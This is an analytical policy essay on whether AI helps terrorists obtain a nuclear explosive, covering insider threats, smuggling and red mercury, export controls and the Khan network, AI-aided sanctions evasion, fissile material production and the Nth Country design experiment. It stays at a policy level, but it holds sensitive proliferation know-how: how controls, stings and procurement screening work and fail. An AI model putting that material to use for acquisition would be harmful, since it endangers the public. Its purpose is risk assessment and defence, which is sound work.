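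Other controls work regardless of an employee's intentions. Under a two-person rule, nobody can enter a store or handle the material alone, so a group would have to recruit two people. If its chance with each were one in 1,000, and the two were independent, its chance with both would be one in a million. The true chance would be higher because colleagues can influence each other, and two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to kill her in 1984. Robbers can also coerce both people. In Northern Ireland in 2004, they took two bank managers' families hostage and emptied a vault that only the two managers together could open. Vetting doesn't prevent that kind of crime, which depends on armed men rather than a persuasive chatbot.

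Material accounting means measuring and recording what a site holds, so that losses can be detected. It can deter theft and start the search for missing material early, though it can't physically stop a thief. Its record is mixed. In several known cases, nobody noticed that material was missing until it turned up elsewhere. Sites therefore need better measurement and more frequent checks. They should also compare computer records with the material itself, because AI might make the records easier to falsify.

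AI helps the attacker find people, write to them and win their trust, and the defences at those stages were already weak. The evidence suggests the defender has the advantage during the theft itself, as long as the site enforces a two-person rule and keeps accurate records of its nuclear material. AI therefore probably raises the chance of a theft most at sites where those controls are poor. No experiment shows by how much, though in the earlier hypothetical example one extra percentage point doubled the overall risk.

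## Can AI help buy material or equipment in secret?

A group that can't break into a storage site or recruit an insider could try to buy what it needs. The markets for fissile material and controlled equipment are very different. Hardly anyone has fissile material to sell, and many of the people who offer it are lying or work for the police. Controlled equipment is easier to find because ordinary firms make and sell it legally, but governments restrict who may have the most sensitive kinds. AI could help a buyer in either market, but it could also help the people trying to cheat or catch him.

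### The trade in stolen material

The fullest account of the sellers, *Nuclear Smuggling Chains* (Zaitseva and Hand, 2003), is now old. It studstudies 700 trafficking incidents that a Stanford University database recorded for 1991 to 2002, and lists only seven known thefts or attempted thefts of weapons-usable material. The thieves held junior jobs, and in all but one case they got the material out without anyone noticing. The Russian security services caught them weeks or months later, when they tried to sell it.

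Many sellers and middlemen had little idea what they were doing. A St Petersburg butcher persuaded a relative to steal highly enriched uranium, kept it in his refrigerator so it wouldn't spoil, and apparently offered samples at weekly markets. Six unemployed men in Vilnius took almost a kilogram of caesium to a physics institute to find out what it was worth. It was caesium-133, the ordinary, non-radioactive form. Another man tried to pass off depleted uranium, a by-product of enrichment, as weapons-grade.

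These are the people police noticed, and Zaitseva and Hand point out that amateurs are the easiest to detect. In ASIS International's *Sleuthing Nuclear Smuggling* (2009), however, the crime researcher Louise Shelley and the journalist Michael Bronner describe the smuggling networks as loose and far more complex than Western crime syndicates. Bronner had investigated a 2006 case in which four men tried to sell 100 grams of genuine highly enriched uranium to an undercover agent in Georgia.

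The buyers in smuggling cases have often been undercover police. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Black Market With Suspected Russian Links Seeks Islamic State Extremists* (2015) describes four stings in Moldova over five years, carried out with help from the FBI. In one case, according to India TV, the sellers wanted their caesium to reach the Islamic State. The caesium could have been used in a dirty bomb but not in a nuclear explosive. Police arrested three men, but a suspected Russian intelligence officer and the rest of the caesium disappeared. Bunn told the reporters that real smugglers were apparently connecting with real buyers, though it isn't clear whether the Moldovan cases were part of a wider trade.

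### The red mercury hoax

Red mercury doesn't exist, at least not with the powers its sellers claim. In the late 1980s the Soviet and Western press began to report that it was very important in nuclear weapons, but never explained exactly what it was. Buyers started asking for it, and its supposed properties changed to suit them. It was variously said to be a short cut to a bomb, part of a missile guidance system or a paint that hid aircraft from radar.

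Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes a 1997 article that put the asking price for red mercury at $100,000 to $300,000 per kilogram. Some sellers used containers with radiation warning symbols. The samples police seized contained common mercury compounds, or mercury mixed with red dye.

The hoax worked partly because real weapon designs are secret. A buyer who read that no scientist had heard of red mercury could conclude that scientists were hiding it. The New Republic recounts a 2015 New York Times Magazine report about a smuggler looking for red mercury for the Islamic State. When told it was fake, he answered, "I have seen it with my own eyes."

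Investigators have used the hoax too. In 2004 British police worked with a tabloid reporter to trap several men, then arrested them on suspicion of trying to buy a kilogram of the substance. Three of the men stood trial and were acquitted in 2006. This operation targeted buyers, whereas police in Moldova and Georgia had posed as buyers to catch sellers.

### Can AI tell a buyer what is real?

A chatbot would tell a buyer that red mercury is a hoax, but the same information is in an encyclopaedia, so AI adds almost nothing. The Islamic State's smuggler had already heard that it was a hoax and rejected the claim.

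AI might be more useful against a subtler fraud, by explaining what a seller's documents should contain and pointing out contradictions. But convincing documents prove very little about what is in the container. VQR, an American magazine, describes a sting in Ukraine that followed a six-month investigation. The documents suggested that the container came from a Russian nuclear weapons facility and held plutonium. A laboratory found americium-241, a common radioactive substance that is no use in a nuclear weapon. The documents had misled the security service, which had far better resources than most terrorist groups.

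Someone has to measure the material to verify it, and a language model can't do that from a photograph or a certificate. Even a genuine sample wouldn't show that the seller had more, or that he wasn't an undercover police officer.

AI makes it easier to produce a false offer, because it is good at creating the plausible documents and identity a swindler needs. An undercover officer needs much the same things. The AI in the romance-scam experiment kept up a false identity well, and a small police team could use that ability as readily as a criminal could.

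Suppose, for illustration, that a group receives 200 offers of fissile material and one is real. The group recognises a real offer nine times in ten, but it also believes one false offer in ten. It will believe about 20 false offers, so any offer it believes has only about a 4 per cent chance of being real. If AI helps the group so that it believes only one false offer in a hundred, that chance rises to about 31 per cent. But if AI also lets swindlers and police produce ten times as many false offers, the chance falls back to about 4 per cent, and the group has more offers to investigate, any of which could be a trap.

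AI may help sellers more than buyers. The thieves in Zaitseva and Hand's cases got caught while selling, often because they didn't know things a chatbot could have told them. A better-informed thief might not take his uranium to a market. He would still have to find a buyer among strangers, some of them police, but authorities who have relied on sellers' mistakes should expect fewer of them.

### Controlled equipment and the Khan network

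Export controls begin with a list of goods that could help a weapons programme. Many of these goods are dual-use, meaning ordinary industry also needs them. A firm that wants to send a listed item abroad must apply for a licence and tell the government who will use it and for what. Officials can refuse, or check later that the item is where it should be. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes most of the main exporting countries, agrees on common lists. Since 2004, a UN Security Council resolution has required every country to have controls that help keep such goods from non-state groups.

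Manufacturers are supposed to know their customers, and banks that finance the trade also make checks. According to Trade Treasury Payments' *Trade finance's new front line*, a bank has to consider what the goods are, how the paperwork describes them, where they are going and who is involved. Many banks still do this with manual reviews, fixed lists and keyword filters.

The best-known failure of these controls involved Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch firm in Europe's uranium enrichment industry and brought designs and knowledge of its suppliers back to Pakistan. Pakistan then bought much of the equipment for its own enrichment programme from Western companies. Khan later sold the technology to customers including Iran, North Korea and Libya. Businessmen in several countries acted as intermediaries, and a factory in Malaysia made parts but said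 it had not known they were for a nuclear programme. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying equipment to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

An official looking at one sale could easily miss the network, because the suspicious pattern was spread across many sales in different countries. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), the network's discovery showed that inspecting nuclear sites was not enough, and led governments to combine data on trade, shipping and business connections.

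The Libyan case also shows that equipment is of little use by itself. Libya had oil money, its own territory and help from probably the best-connected supplier ever, but it had produced no weapons-usable uranium when it gave up.

### False suppliers and false customers

*Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain* (2025) examines how AI might help someone deceive the nuclear industry. Case Lackner and Zarka based it on a two-day workshop with 23 experts in Vienna in January 2025. They worry mainly that counterfeit parts will get into nuclear plants, and that these parts might fail or give hackers a way in. Counterfeit parts were a problem long before AI. In 1990 American government auditors reported that over 60 per cent of the country's operating nuclear plants had or were suspected of having counterfeit or substandard parts.

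AI could make the deception more convincing. Case Lackner and Zarka say somebody posing as a trusted supplier could use AI to produce false test results and certificates, or to imitate a real person on video. Companies have already fallen for similar tricks. In 2024, despite video interviews and background checks, a computer security training firm hired a North Korean hacker who had used AI to create a false identity. In the near term, Case Lackner and Zarka expect AI to improve existing kinds of attack more than create new ones.

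A terrorist group would instead need to pose as a legitimate customer. The same tools would help, but this is a different task, and there is little evidence on it. Bajema and Zarka say that AI may help people obtain nuclear-related goods covertly. In their survey, though, the chemical weapons experts were the ones who specifically mentioned posing as a legitimate company, and they added that invented facts and poor data limit how well this works.

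Arnold (2026) gives the strongest warning in *Algorithms of Evasion*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Arnold used to sit on the UN panel that investigated North Korea's sanctions violations. He argues that AI is making established kinds of sanctions evasion faster and larger in scale. Evaders are often caught through mistakes in their paperwork, and AI makes fewer of them. He also worries about AI agents that could run much of a scheme themselves. Police usually break up a network by arresting its most important members, but an agent is easy to copy and replace.

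Much of this is a forecast. Arnold's best evidence concerns fraud and North Koreans who use false identities to get remote computer jobs. Those jobs earn money for the weapons programme but don't involve buying equipment for it. He quotes the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets rules against money laundering, as saying in 2025 that evidence on AI in this area was "too nascent to draw conclusions". AI agents have improved a good deal since then, so a lack of cases from 2025 is only mildly reassuring.

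Covert buyers are also easy to deceive, since they can't complain to the authorities or openly ask other customers about a supplier. Case Lackner and Zarka cite the pagers and walkie-talkies that exploded in Lebanon in 2024, killing more than 30 people. Israeli agents had reportedly hidden explosives in them and sold them to Hezbollah under a legitimate brand. Hezbollah was richer and more experienced than almost any group that might try to build a nuclear device. If AI makes false suppliers more convincing, intelligence services can also use it to deceive buyers.

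### Using AI to spot suspicious trade

Researchers have better measurements of how much AI helps detect secret purchases than of how much it helps conceal them. In a two-year pilot, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used machine learning to search public trade records. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* reports that automated data preparation saved hundreds of hours and helped identify twice as many potentially high-risk companies and other entities as earlier manual efforts. The software could pick out 50 new leads for human review from more than four million records. The US government added at least ten of the entities the project identified to an export control list.

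Ten additions to a government list are a real result, because officials had to find the evidence good enough to act on. But the published summary omits how many leads turned out to be innocent, and nobody can know how many guilty traders the software missed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests that proliferators may one day be unable to escape detection. That seems too hopeful, since buyers will change their behaviour as detection improves.

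Arnold reports that in an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, AI was 26 per cent better at identifying unfamiliar criminal behaviour in payment data. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of cases was caught before. The same improvement could mean a rise from 10 to about 13 per cent, or from 50 to 63 per cent. The experiment also used everyday retail payments, which may have little in common with the purchase of specialised machinery. Privacy law often prevents banks in different countries from pooling their data, so each may see only a fragment of a scheme like Khan's.

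Allison and Herzog try to describe the contest with an index, RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t), where P is a country's ability to hide a weapons programme at time t and D is the ability of others to detect it. They start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30, with detection ahead. P then grows along an S-shaped curve as AI and other technologies improve. D rises in steps, because governments have usually improved detection only after a crisis. If P gains more than 30 points before the next step, hiding overtakes detection.

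Allison and Herzog make clear that the starting values are assumptions, so the model can't predict whether or when this will happen. The trade-data pilot found new suspects in records that were already public, which is a reason to doubt that detection has to wait for a crisis. But a successful pilot changes little until governments use the method routinely, and they are slow to do that.

### Why equipment matters more to a state

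*A Nuclear Economy* (Cunningham, 2025) lists North Korea, Iran and Syria among the most active users of illicit finance for weapons programmes. States have the most to gain from secret procurement because they can make their own fissile material. They have land, trained staff and time, so equipment may be the main thing they lack. But they have to make many purchases over a long period, which gives investigators a pattern to find.

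A terrorist group that lacks material would have little use for enrichment equipment without the rest of an industrial programme. Fabrication equipment would matter only if the group already had material. In the earlier invented example, suppose better procurement raises the chance of successful fabrication from 30 to 40 per cent. The overall chance of success then rises by a third, from 0.126 to 0.168 per cent, but it can't exceed the 1 per cent chance of getting the material.

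If the group can get material only by buying it, and a flood of AI-generated false offers halves its chance of finding a real one, its overall chance falls to 0.084 per cent, lower than before it had any help. A group that already had material would avoid this loss and still gain from better procurement. It would also make fewer purchases than a state, so software that looks for patterns in trade would be less likely to detect it.

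AI could still help terrorists indirectly if it helps states buy material or equipment. Khan's known customers were governments, and any country that makes fissile material has to guard it. If AI helps one more country build an enrichment plant in secret, there will be another stock that could be stolen from, and international inspectors may not know the stock exists.

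## Could a group use AI to produce its own fissile material?

Every route to the material so far has begun with uranium or plutonium that a state had already made. A group that could use AI to make its own would not have to steal or buy any, so better guards, inventories and police stings would do little to stop it. In the earlier invented example, a group had a 1 per cent chance of getting material. If it also had a separate one-in-ten chance of producing some, its chance of getting material either way would be about 11 per cent. Its overall chance of causing a nuclear explosion would then rise from 0.126 to about 1.4 per cent, which is more than it would gain from perfect help with every step except getting the material. If its chance of producing material were one in a million, its overall chance would barely change.

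### What production requires

To enrich uranium, a group would first have to mine or buy the ore, refine it and convert it into a form that enrichment machines can use, which takes several industrial operations. It would then need an enrichment plant. Most of the industry uses gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning machines built with great precision from special materials. A plant runs many connected centrifuges for long periods, so it needs a reliable electricity supply and staff who can tell when a machine is about to fail.

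A group could build a smaller plant, which would be easier to hide but would have to run for longer. Unlike a state, a group that the police might find at any time can't count on having years to wait.

To get plutonium, a group would need its own reactor or someone else's spent fuel, which is hard to steal because it is heavy and radioactive. The group would then have to build a plant to separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Its people could not safely enter the plant, so they would have to repair it by remote control.

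Producing fissile material is harder to hide than the later steps. Allison and Herzog point out that people can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, whereas enrichment and reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large, visible buildings. Governments have therefore concentrated on monitoring production.

Bajema and Zarka think AI could help to optimise enrichment and make some components more efficiently, but they write that it "cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium". That is true, as it is of a textbook or a hired engineer, but the important question is how far AI could reduce the people, money and time a group would need. The best guide to what a group would need without AI is what states have needed.

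### What it took Iraq, Pakistan and Iran

Iraq's secret programme is the best documented, because United Nations inspectors took it apart after the Gulf War of 1991. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and valued its equipment and staff between 1981 and 1991 at $5 billion to $10 billion. Despite this effort, Iraq was still 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Iraq Nuclear Facilities* gives a much lower staff figure of about 7,000 in total for the two main organisations at the programme's height.

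Iraq spent as much as $8 billion on one enrichment method but lacked the hands-on experience to move its centrifuges from the laboratory to large-scale production, according to *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

These figures overstate what a terrorist group would need. Iraq was trying several enrichment methods at once and seems to have wanted a continuing supply for an arsenal, while a group might want only enough for one device. But even if a smaller effort needed only a tenth of the lower staff estimate, that would be 700 people, and a group of 20 would need AI to do the work of the other 680.

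Iraq's long-range programme would probably have yielded a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, so producing fissile material was a realistic aim for a country with oil money and a decade to spare. But even Iraq turned to material it already had when it wanted a bomb quickly. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* describes a crash programme to build one or two weapons from highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel that was under international inspection.

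Khan brought centrifuge plans home to Pakistan from Europe. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery explains why they helped less than one might expect. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, described a machine that its European owners had already abandoned, and left out the designers' reasons for their choices. Pakistan dropped its work on a simpler machine to use the plans. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan's eventual design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for simpler designs that countries developed themselves.

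Iran bought its technology from Khan and had the same difficulties. Its engineers recognised that the original centrifuge was poor, but they could not test their first one based on a newer design until 2009, seven years after Iran's undeclared enrichment work became public.

The two-year average comes from Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, whose research is the best evidence that production may be easier than Iraq's spending suggests. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", which many or most developing countries could now assemble. He thinks the necessary technology has stayed the same while countries' abilities have grown. According to MIT News, he also concludes that existing technology controls would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

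Kemp's "minimum" applies to a country with its own laboratories, lawful suppliers and no police force looking for its engineers. In his comparison, Pakistan lost years partly because it chose an unsuitable design, which good technical advice might have prevented. A small state with a competent team could therefore save a lot of time with AI. A terrorist group would get the same advice but would still have to assemble the team and build the plant.

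### Aum Shinrikyo in Australia

Aum Shinrikyo is the only terrorist group known to have taken practical steps towards producing its own fissile material, and it did not get past the ore stage. In April 1993 three members flew to Perth and had an estate agent show them remote farms, according to *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. At each farm they went off alone for hours with a laptop and put electrodes in the ground.

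The cult chose a sheep station of about 500,000 acres in an area with a known uranium deposit. It paid about $400,000 for the station and about $4,700 each for eight mining leases. Together these cost less than a ten-thousandth of the lowest cost estimate for Iraq's programme. Members asked a geologist what a ship would cost and told her that they wanted to export uranium ore in drums. In September the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, arrived with 24 followers. The group paid over $20,000 in excess baggage fees for mining equipment and other luggage.

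Customs officers seized chemicals from the luggage, and the next month Australia refused to let Asahara and many of his followers return. RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005) says the cult found little uranium and gave up mining, which had proved extremely difficult. The cult sold the station in July 1994 for $237,000.

Nobody knows how committed the cult was to this plan. The main evidence of a nuclear aim is the mining leases, the conversation with the geologist and ten pages of notes on Australian uranium by the member who ran the search. But the farm manager the cult hired saw no mineral exploration. Australian investigators later found traces of the nerve agent sarin near 29 dead sheep, so the cult was also using the station to test chemical weapons.

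Aum had more talent than most groups. According to RAND, it had over 300 scientists, with degrees in subjects such as medicine and biochemistry, though many were second-rate. None was clearly a nuclear physicist, but the cult reportedly recruited at least two nuclear scientists in Russia. It was also short of time, because Asahara had predicted that Armageddon would begin in 1995.

A modern AI system could have supplied much of the missing physics. Aum would probably also have learned from it that uranium ore needs long industrial processing and that almost all the uranium in the ore is the wrong isotope. The cult would have understood its problem sooner but would still have lacked an enrichment plant.

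### Allison and Herzog's model

Allison and Herzog make the fullest argument that AI could change the odds of secret production, and their argument concerns states. Their index from the discussion of secret trade, RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t), subtracts the ability to detect a programme (D) from the ability to hide one (P). They assume that P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30. Hiding has the advantage once the index rises above zero.

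P follows an S-curve:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the number of years from 2025 and g is the growth rate. The ceiling of 120 represents limits on materials and output that would remain no matter how good AI became at design. At first, P doubles about every three years in the "Limited AI" case, every 25 months in "Disruptive AI", and every seven months in "Transformative AI".

With ordinary progress, D steps up by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. With a "moonshot", a large and early investment in detection, it steps up by 12 points in year 1 and by 10 points in each of years 3 and 6.

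The index then determines the chance that a secret programme escapes detection:

chance of escape = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−0.4 × RAI))

The moonshot changes the 0.4 to 0.6, so each point of advantage has a larger effect. Allison and Herzog cap the chance of escape at 90 per cent because they assume there is always some chance of discovery. They also assume 0.05 attempts a year worldwide, equivalent to ten technically advanced countries each having a 0.5 per cent annual chance of starting a secret programme. The expected number of undetected programmes, R, is the yearly rate of attempts multiplied by the chance of escape, summed over ten years. The chance of at least one undetected programme is 1 − e^(−R).

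In a further set of runs, more states try to start a programme when hiding has a large advantage over detection, and the rate of attempts can rise to four times its original level. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| Case | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Moonshot, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
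| Limited AI | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early spending on detection works well if hiding improves at a moderate pace. They find that improving detection two years sooner can help more than doubling the size of the improvement. If hiding improves very fast, they would focus more on restricting the technology, for example through export controls on AI models, and on reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

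Most of these results depend on when hiding overtakes detection. With ordinary detection, that happens after about 6.3 years in the Limited case, 4.4 in the Disruptive case and 1.1 in the Transformative case. The chance of escape then quickly approaches 90 per cent, so each remaining year of the decade adds about 0.045 to R. The Limited case has 3.7 years left, which gives 0.17, and the Transformative case has 8.9, which gives 0.40. Allison and Herzog report the same values. The first column of the table therefore measures little more than how many years of the decade remain after hiding overtakes detection.

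The ten-year limit also makes the moonshot look more effective than it would over a longer period. In the Limited case, P has almost caught up with the improved detectors by the end of the decade and, according to the formula, overtakes them about four months later, so a 12-year calculation would not have shown the risk almost disappearing.

The starting point is also hard to believe. At an index of −30, the formula gives a secret programme less than one chance in 100,000 of escaping notice. Allison and Herzog say they matched the formula to the inspectors' goal of detecting about 90 per cent of significant diversions, which would leave about one chance in ten of escaping notice. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's programme before 1991. If detection is less reliable today than the model implies, some of the danger it predicts for the future already exists.

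The paper's fastest growth rate is based on how fast some AI abilities were doubling in 2025, and AI models have improved at least that quickly since. But doubling the length of the software tasks a model can complete does not make an enrichment plant twice as hard to find, and the paper has no measurement that connects the two.

The model counts every undetected attempt as a success, which is its biggest limitation as a guide to terrorism. This simplification is tolerable for an advanced country that knows the whole fuel cycle, but a small group could stay hidden for ten years and still produce nothing. Aum got its leases, laboratory and mining tools without anyone recognising a nuclear project, and it still failed.

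### Can organisations absorb the technology?

Montgomery doubts that new technology will help proliferators much. He divides its spread into four stages. People first gain access to it, then use it, then fit it into their existing systems, and finally other countries react. A programme can stall at any stage. Engineers may lack the tacit knowledge to use a design, local industry may be unable to make the parts, or managers may keep changing plans.

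Montgomery treats Khan's network as a hard test of his view, because it gave customers designs and equipment directly. The customers still struggled. Their centrifuges used the same parts, which made purchases easier to recognise, and by 2000 American and British intelligence knew that Khan was supplying Libya. The agencies followed parts from the factory to the ship that Western governments stopped in 2003. He concludes that, on balance, the spread of centrifuges slowed these programmes. North Korea did better, because it chose a superior design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. However, its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium.

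Allison and Herzog answer that Montgomery's cases involve specialised hardware, while AI is a general-purpose commercial product, so most countries will already have people who are good at using it. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the military's drone operations. They also expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies, pass on some tacit knowledge automatically, and combine with 3D printing to get around suppliers.

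This answer works well for AI itself but less well for enrichment. A country that wants to use language models in a weapons programme won't have much trouble finding people who can. Ukraine's hobbyists already knew how to fly and repair the drones the army needed, and they could crash a cheap one and try again. Very few people have comparable experience with centrifuges, and skill with a chatbot doesn't replace it.

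Montgomery's objection applies more strongly to most terrorist groups, which have no industry behind them and cannot openly recruit engineers. But some of the obstacles he describes arise in large organisations. Pakistan's uranium and plutonium programmes competed with each other, and Montgomery mentions the conservatism of military establishments. A group of 20 people would have less trouble agreeing on a plan.

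### What AI, 3D printing and lasers would have to achieve

In Allison and Herzog's worst case, frontier models could rival entire weapon design teams within a few years. Such models would replace only part of a production programme's staff. Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq's nuclear programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, so it would have needed most of its staff even if AI had done all the scientists' work. For a small group to produce its own material, AI would also have to run and repair the machinery, with robots doing most of the physical work.

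3D printing would have to replace specialist factories. Allison and Herzog think that printed parts could make a weapons programme smaller and less conspicuous. Montgomery points out that printers are slow and struggle with large components, that people still have to prepare and finish the work by hand, and that engineers know less about how printed parts behave than about conventional ones. Some of the metal powders are already under export control. Experts at a 2018 workshop held by the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, judged the risk at the time to be low, partly because they had little data on whether any country was using printing in its nuclear production. That lack of data was weak evidence of low risk, and printers have improved since then. Even with a perfect printer, the group would still need uranium, a building and a power supply.

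Newer enrichment methods would help a small group only if they became compact, reliable and easy to obtain. Laser enrichment is the best-known candidate, and it has proved difficult and expensive to develop. According to Acton's *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, the United States Enrichment Corporation gave up on the American laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. In 2003 it dropped an Australian laser process as too expensive, although General Electric bought the rights three years later. AI might shorten such research considerably, but the companies and governments that can afford to build the equipment would benefit first. A terrorist group would then have to steal or copy the equipment.

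A group would need feed material, a plant, staff, power, time and concealment together, so improvement in one of these areas would not be enough. If it had one chance in ten of managing each, and the six were independent, its chance of managing them all would be one in a million. If AI doubled its chance with every requirement, the overall chance would be 64 times higher, but still only about one in 16,000. Broad improvements in AI could therefore multiply a group's chances more through production than through any other route, but those chances would start out tiny. To match the 1 per cent chance of getting material in the earlier example, the group would need a nearly even chance of meeting each requirement.

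### Which signs would appear first?

A group's purchases, travel and property deals would probably attract attention before its plant did. In Aum's case, the estate agent noticed that his customers were evasive, customs officers opened the luggage, and immigration officials refused visas on information from the police. A local board threatened to revoke the farm's lease because several wells were fouled or not working. A Connecticut company became suspicious when the cult tried to buy a laser measuring system whose many uses include measuring plutonium. The company contacted export officials, and the sale fell through.

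But nobody connected these signs. An Australian court fined two members, who said the acid was for gold mining, about $1,750 each for carrying dangerous goods on an aircraft. Police visited the station only after the attack in Tokyo, by which time its new owners had found chemicals and papers in Japanese. AI could help a group invent better cover stories, as with other covert purchases, but it could also help officials connect a land purchase, a customs seizure and a visa application.

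Purchases can also be misread. North Korea's order for aluminium tubes was a sign of enrichment, but a similar Iraqi order turned out to be for rocket motors. 3D printing would replace some of these orders with orders for metal powder, which officials could watch in the same way.

The heat from a working plant could also reveal it. Montgomery notes that a building full of printed centrifuges produces as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges, and that analysts probably discovered a secret North Korean enrichment site through its heat. A very small plant would be harder to detect by its heat, but the group would have to run it for longer, which would give neighbours, suppliers and its own members more time to talk.

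If AI is making fissile material much easier to produce, companies and states should benefit visibly before terrorists do. Enrichment companies want to cut staff and construction time, and they can use AI openly. If a commercial plant ran with a few dozen people, or a poor country built one in a year, that would be a reason to reconsider whether a small group could do the same.

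## Does AI make the design step easier?

A group that can't make its own fissile material has to steal or buy it, but it can work on a design in the meantime. Design depends more on information than any other step, so a language model might seem most useful here. How much it adds depends on how hard design was before language models existed. An American experiment from the 1960s partly shows how hard it was.

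### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1960 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts had begun to worry about the "Nth country", meaning whichever came next. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, began testing whether such a country could design a bomb without access to secrets. It gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The fullest account comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified government records.

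The physicists could read only published work, though the laboratory gave them unclassified computing and technical support. They had to communicate with the committee overseeing them in writing, because they might have learned from a raised eyebrow whether their approach was right. They aimed for an explosion big enough to be "militarily significant" and to affect a small country's foreign relations.

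The laboratory expected the work to take a year. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years. In April 1967 they put the design through a "hypothetical test", without building anything, and judged it credible. They then spent months briefing officials at the CIA, the State Department and elsewhere.

They chose the harder of the two approaches the United States had used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and admitted that the other would have taken much less time. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that this was a logical choice for a scientist, but that a government might care more about quick results.

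The design took three people, but the experiment also estimated what a country would need to produce the material. A plant would cost about $60 million, and running it would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year.

### Was the design any good?

Dobson recalled that after the last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, a senior weapon designer, told the physicists that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Newspapers reported this in 2003, and people have cited the experiment ever since as proof that designing a bomb is easy.

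The historian Alex Wellerstein disagrees in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012). He points out that Frank's remark is a decades-old recollection, and that "the same order of magnitude" could cover a much weaker explosion. The surviving fragments of Eby and Germain's review show that Livermore's own calculations, which used software the physicists didn't have, differed from two of their numbers, and that the reviewers thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein found nothing in the released report to suggest that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work as planned. He guesses that it would have produced a smaller explosion, if any.

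A document that the Archive published in 2025 weakens part of his case. In it, Frank introduces the physicists' briefing and says the experiment was a success, one of only two unclassified facts about it. A State Department official who heard the briefing also called the design "workable". But the official was repeating what the designers had told him, and Frank doesn't define success in the published text. A design could be basically sound and still yield much less than its designers predicted.

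That would have been a serious flaw for a country that wanted a dependable arsenal, but it might not matter to a terrorist group, since even a much smaller explosion in a city would be a catastrophe.

The evidence that would settle the question is still secret. The Energy Department released part of the report in 1995 but withheld the main conclusions, most of the design and the list of publications the physicists had read, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). The Archive has appealed against some of the later deletions, though it accepts that design information deserves special protection.

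### The people it takes

Livermore's physicists were new to weapons but unusually able. When somebody at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested that they could not. The laboratory hired selectively and chose its postdoctoral researchers even more selectively, and he put these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Selden later became chief scientist of the US Air Force. Decades after the experiment, he said that a terrorist group could certainly develop a weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

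In 1987 five veterans of the American weapons programme described the team that a terrorist group would need. They included Theodore Taylor and Carson Mark, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos. The five thought that people who had never worked on nuclear weapons could build a crude device, but only if they met a series of demanding conditions. The team would need at least three or four specialists, and quite possibly more, who between them knew physics, chemistry, metals, explosives and electronics. A group able to raid a building or hijack a truck would not normally have these skills.

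The two accounts are compatible, because the Livermore team only had to produce a design, while Mark and his colleagues were describing people who could also build the device. Wellerstein adds that three physicists with more seniority, relevant experience and some knowledge of engineering and chemistry might have done better than the three at Livermore. For a terrorist group, a range of skills may matter more than exceptional ability in one.

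### How much was left for AI to do?

If three capable people with a library could reach a credible concept in the 1960s, the design step was possible without AI. The published literature has grown enormously since then. Bajema and Zarka call the science behind nuclear weapons "rather simple" and well documented in open sources, although important design details remain classified. In the 1970s and 1980s, American intelligence agencies judged that terrorists might well build a crude bomb if they got the material. A team like Livermore's could already make substantial progress from published sources, so AI would help it only modestly.

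AI would mostly save such a team time. A model can find relevant papers, explain an unfamiliar subject and write software, which might turn years of work into months. But the group can do this work while it is still looking for material. If the search takes five years, finishing the design in one year instead of three doesn't bring an explosion closer. The saving matters more to a group that gets material unexpectedly, for instance when a state collapses, because it has to produce a design while the police are hunting for the group.

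This conclusion rests on a single experiment whose result is partly secret. The participants also had salaries, a laboratory library and no reason to hide. If their design was a failure, the design step is harder than people usually suppose, and there is more difficulty for AI to remove.

### Groups without a physicist

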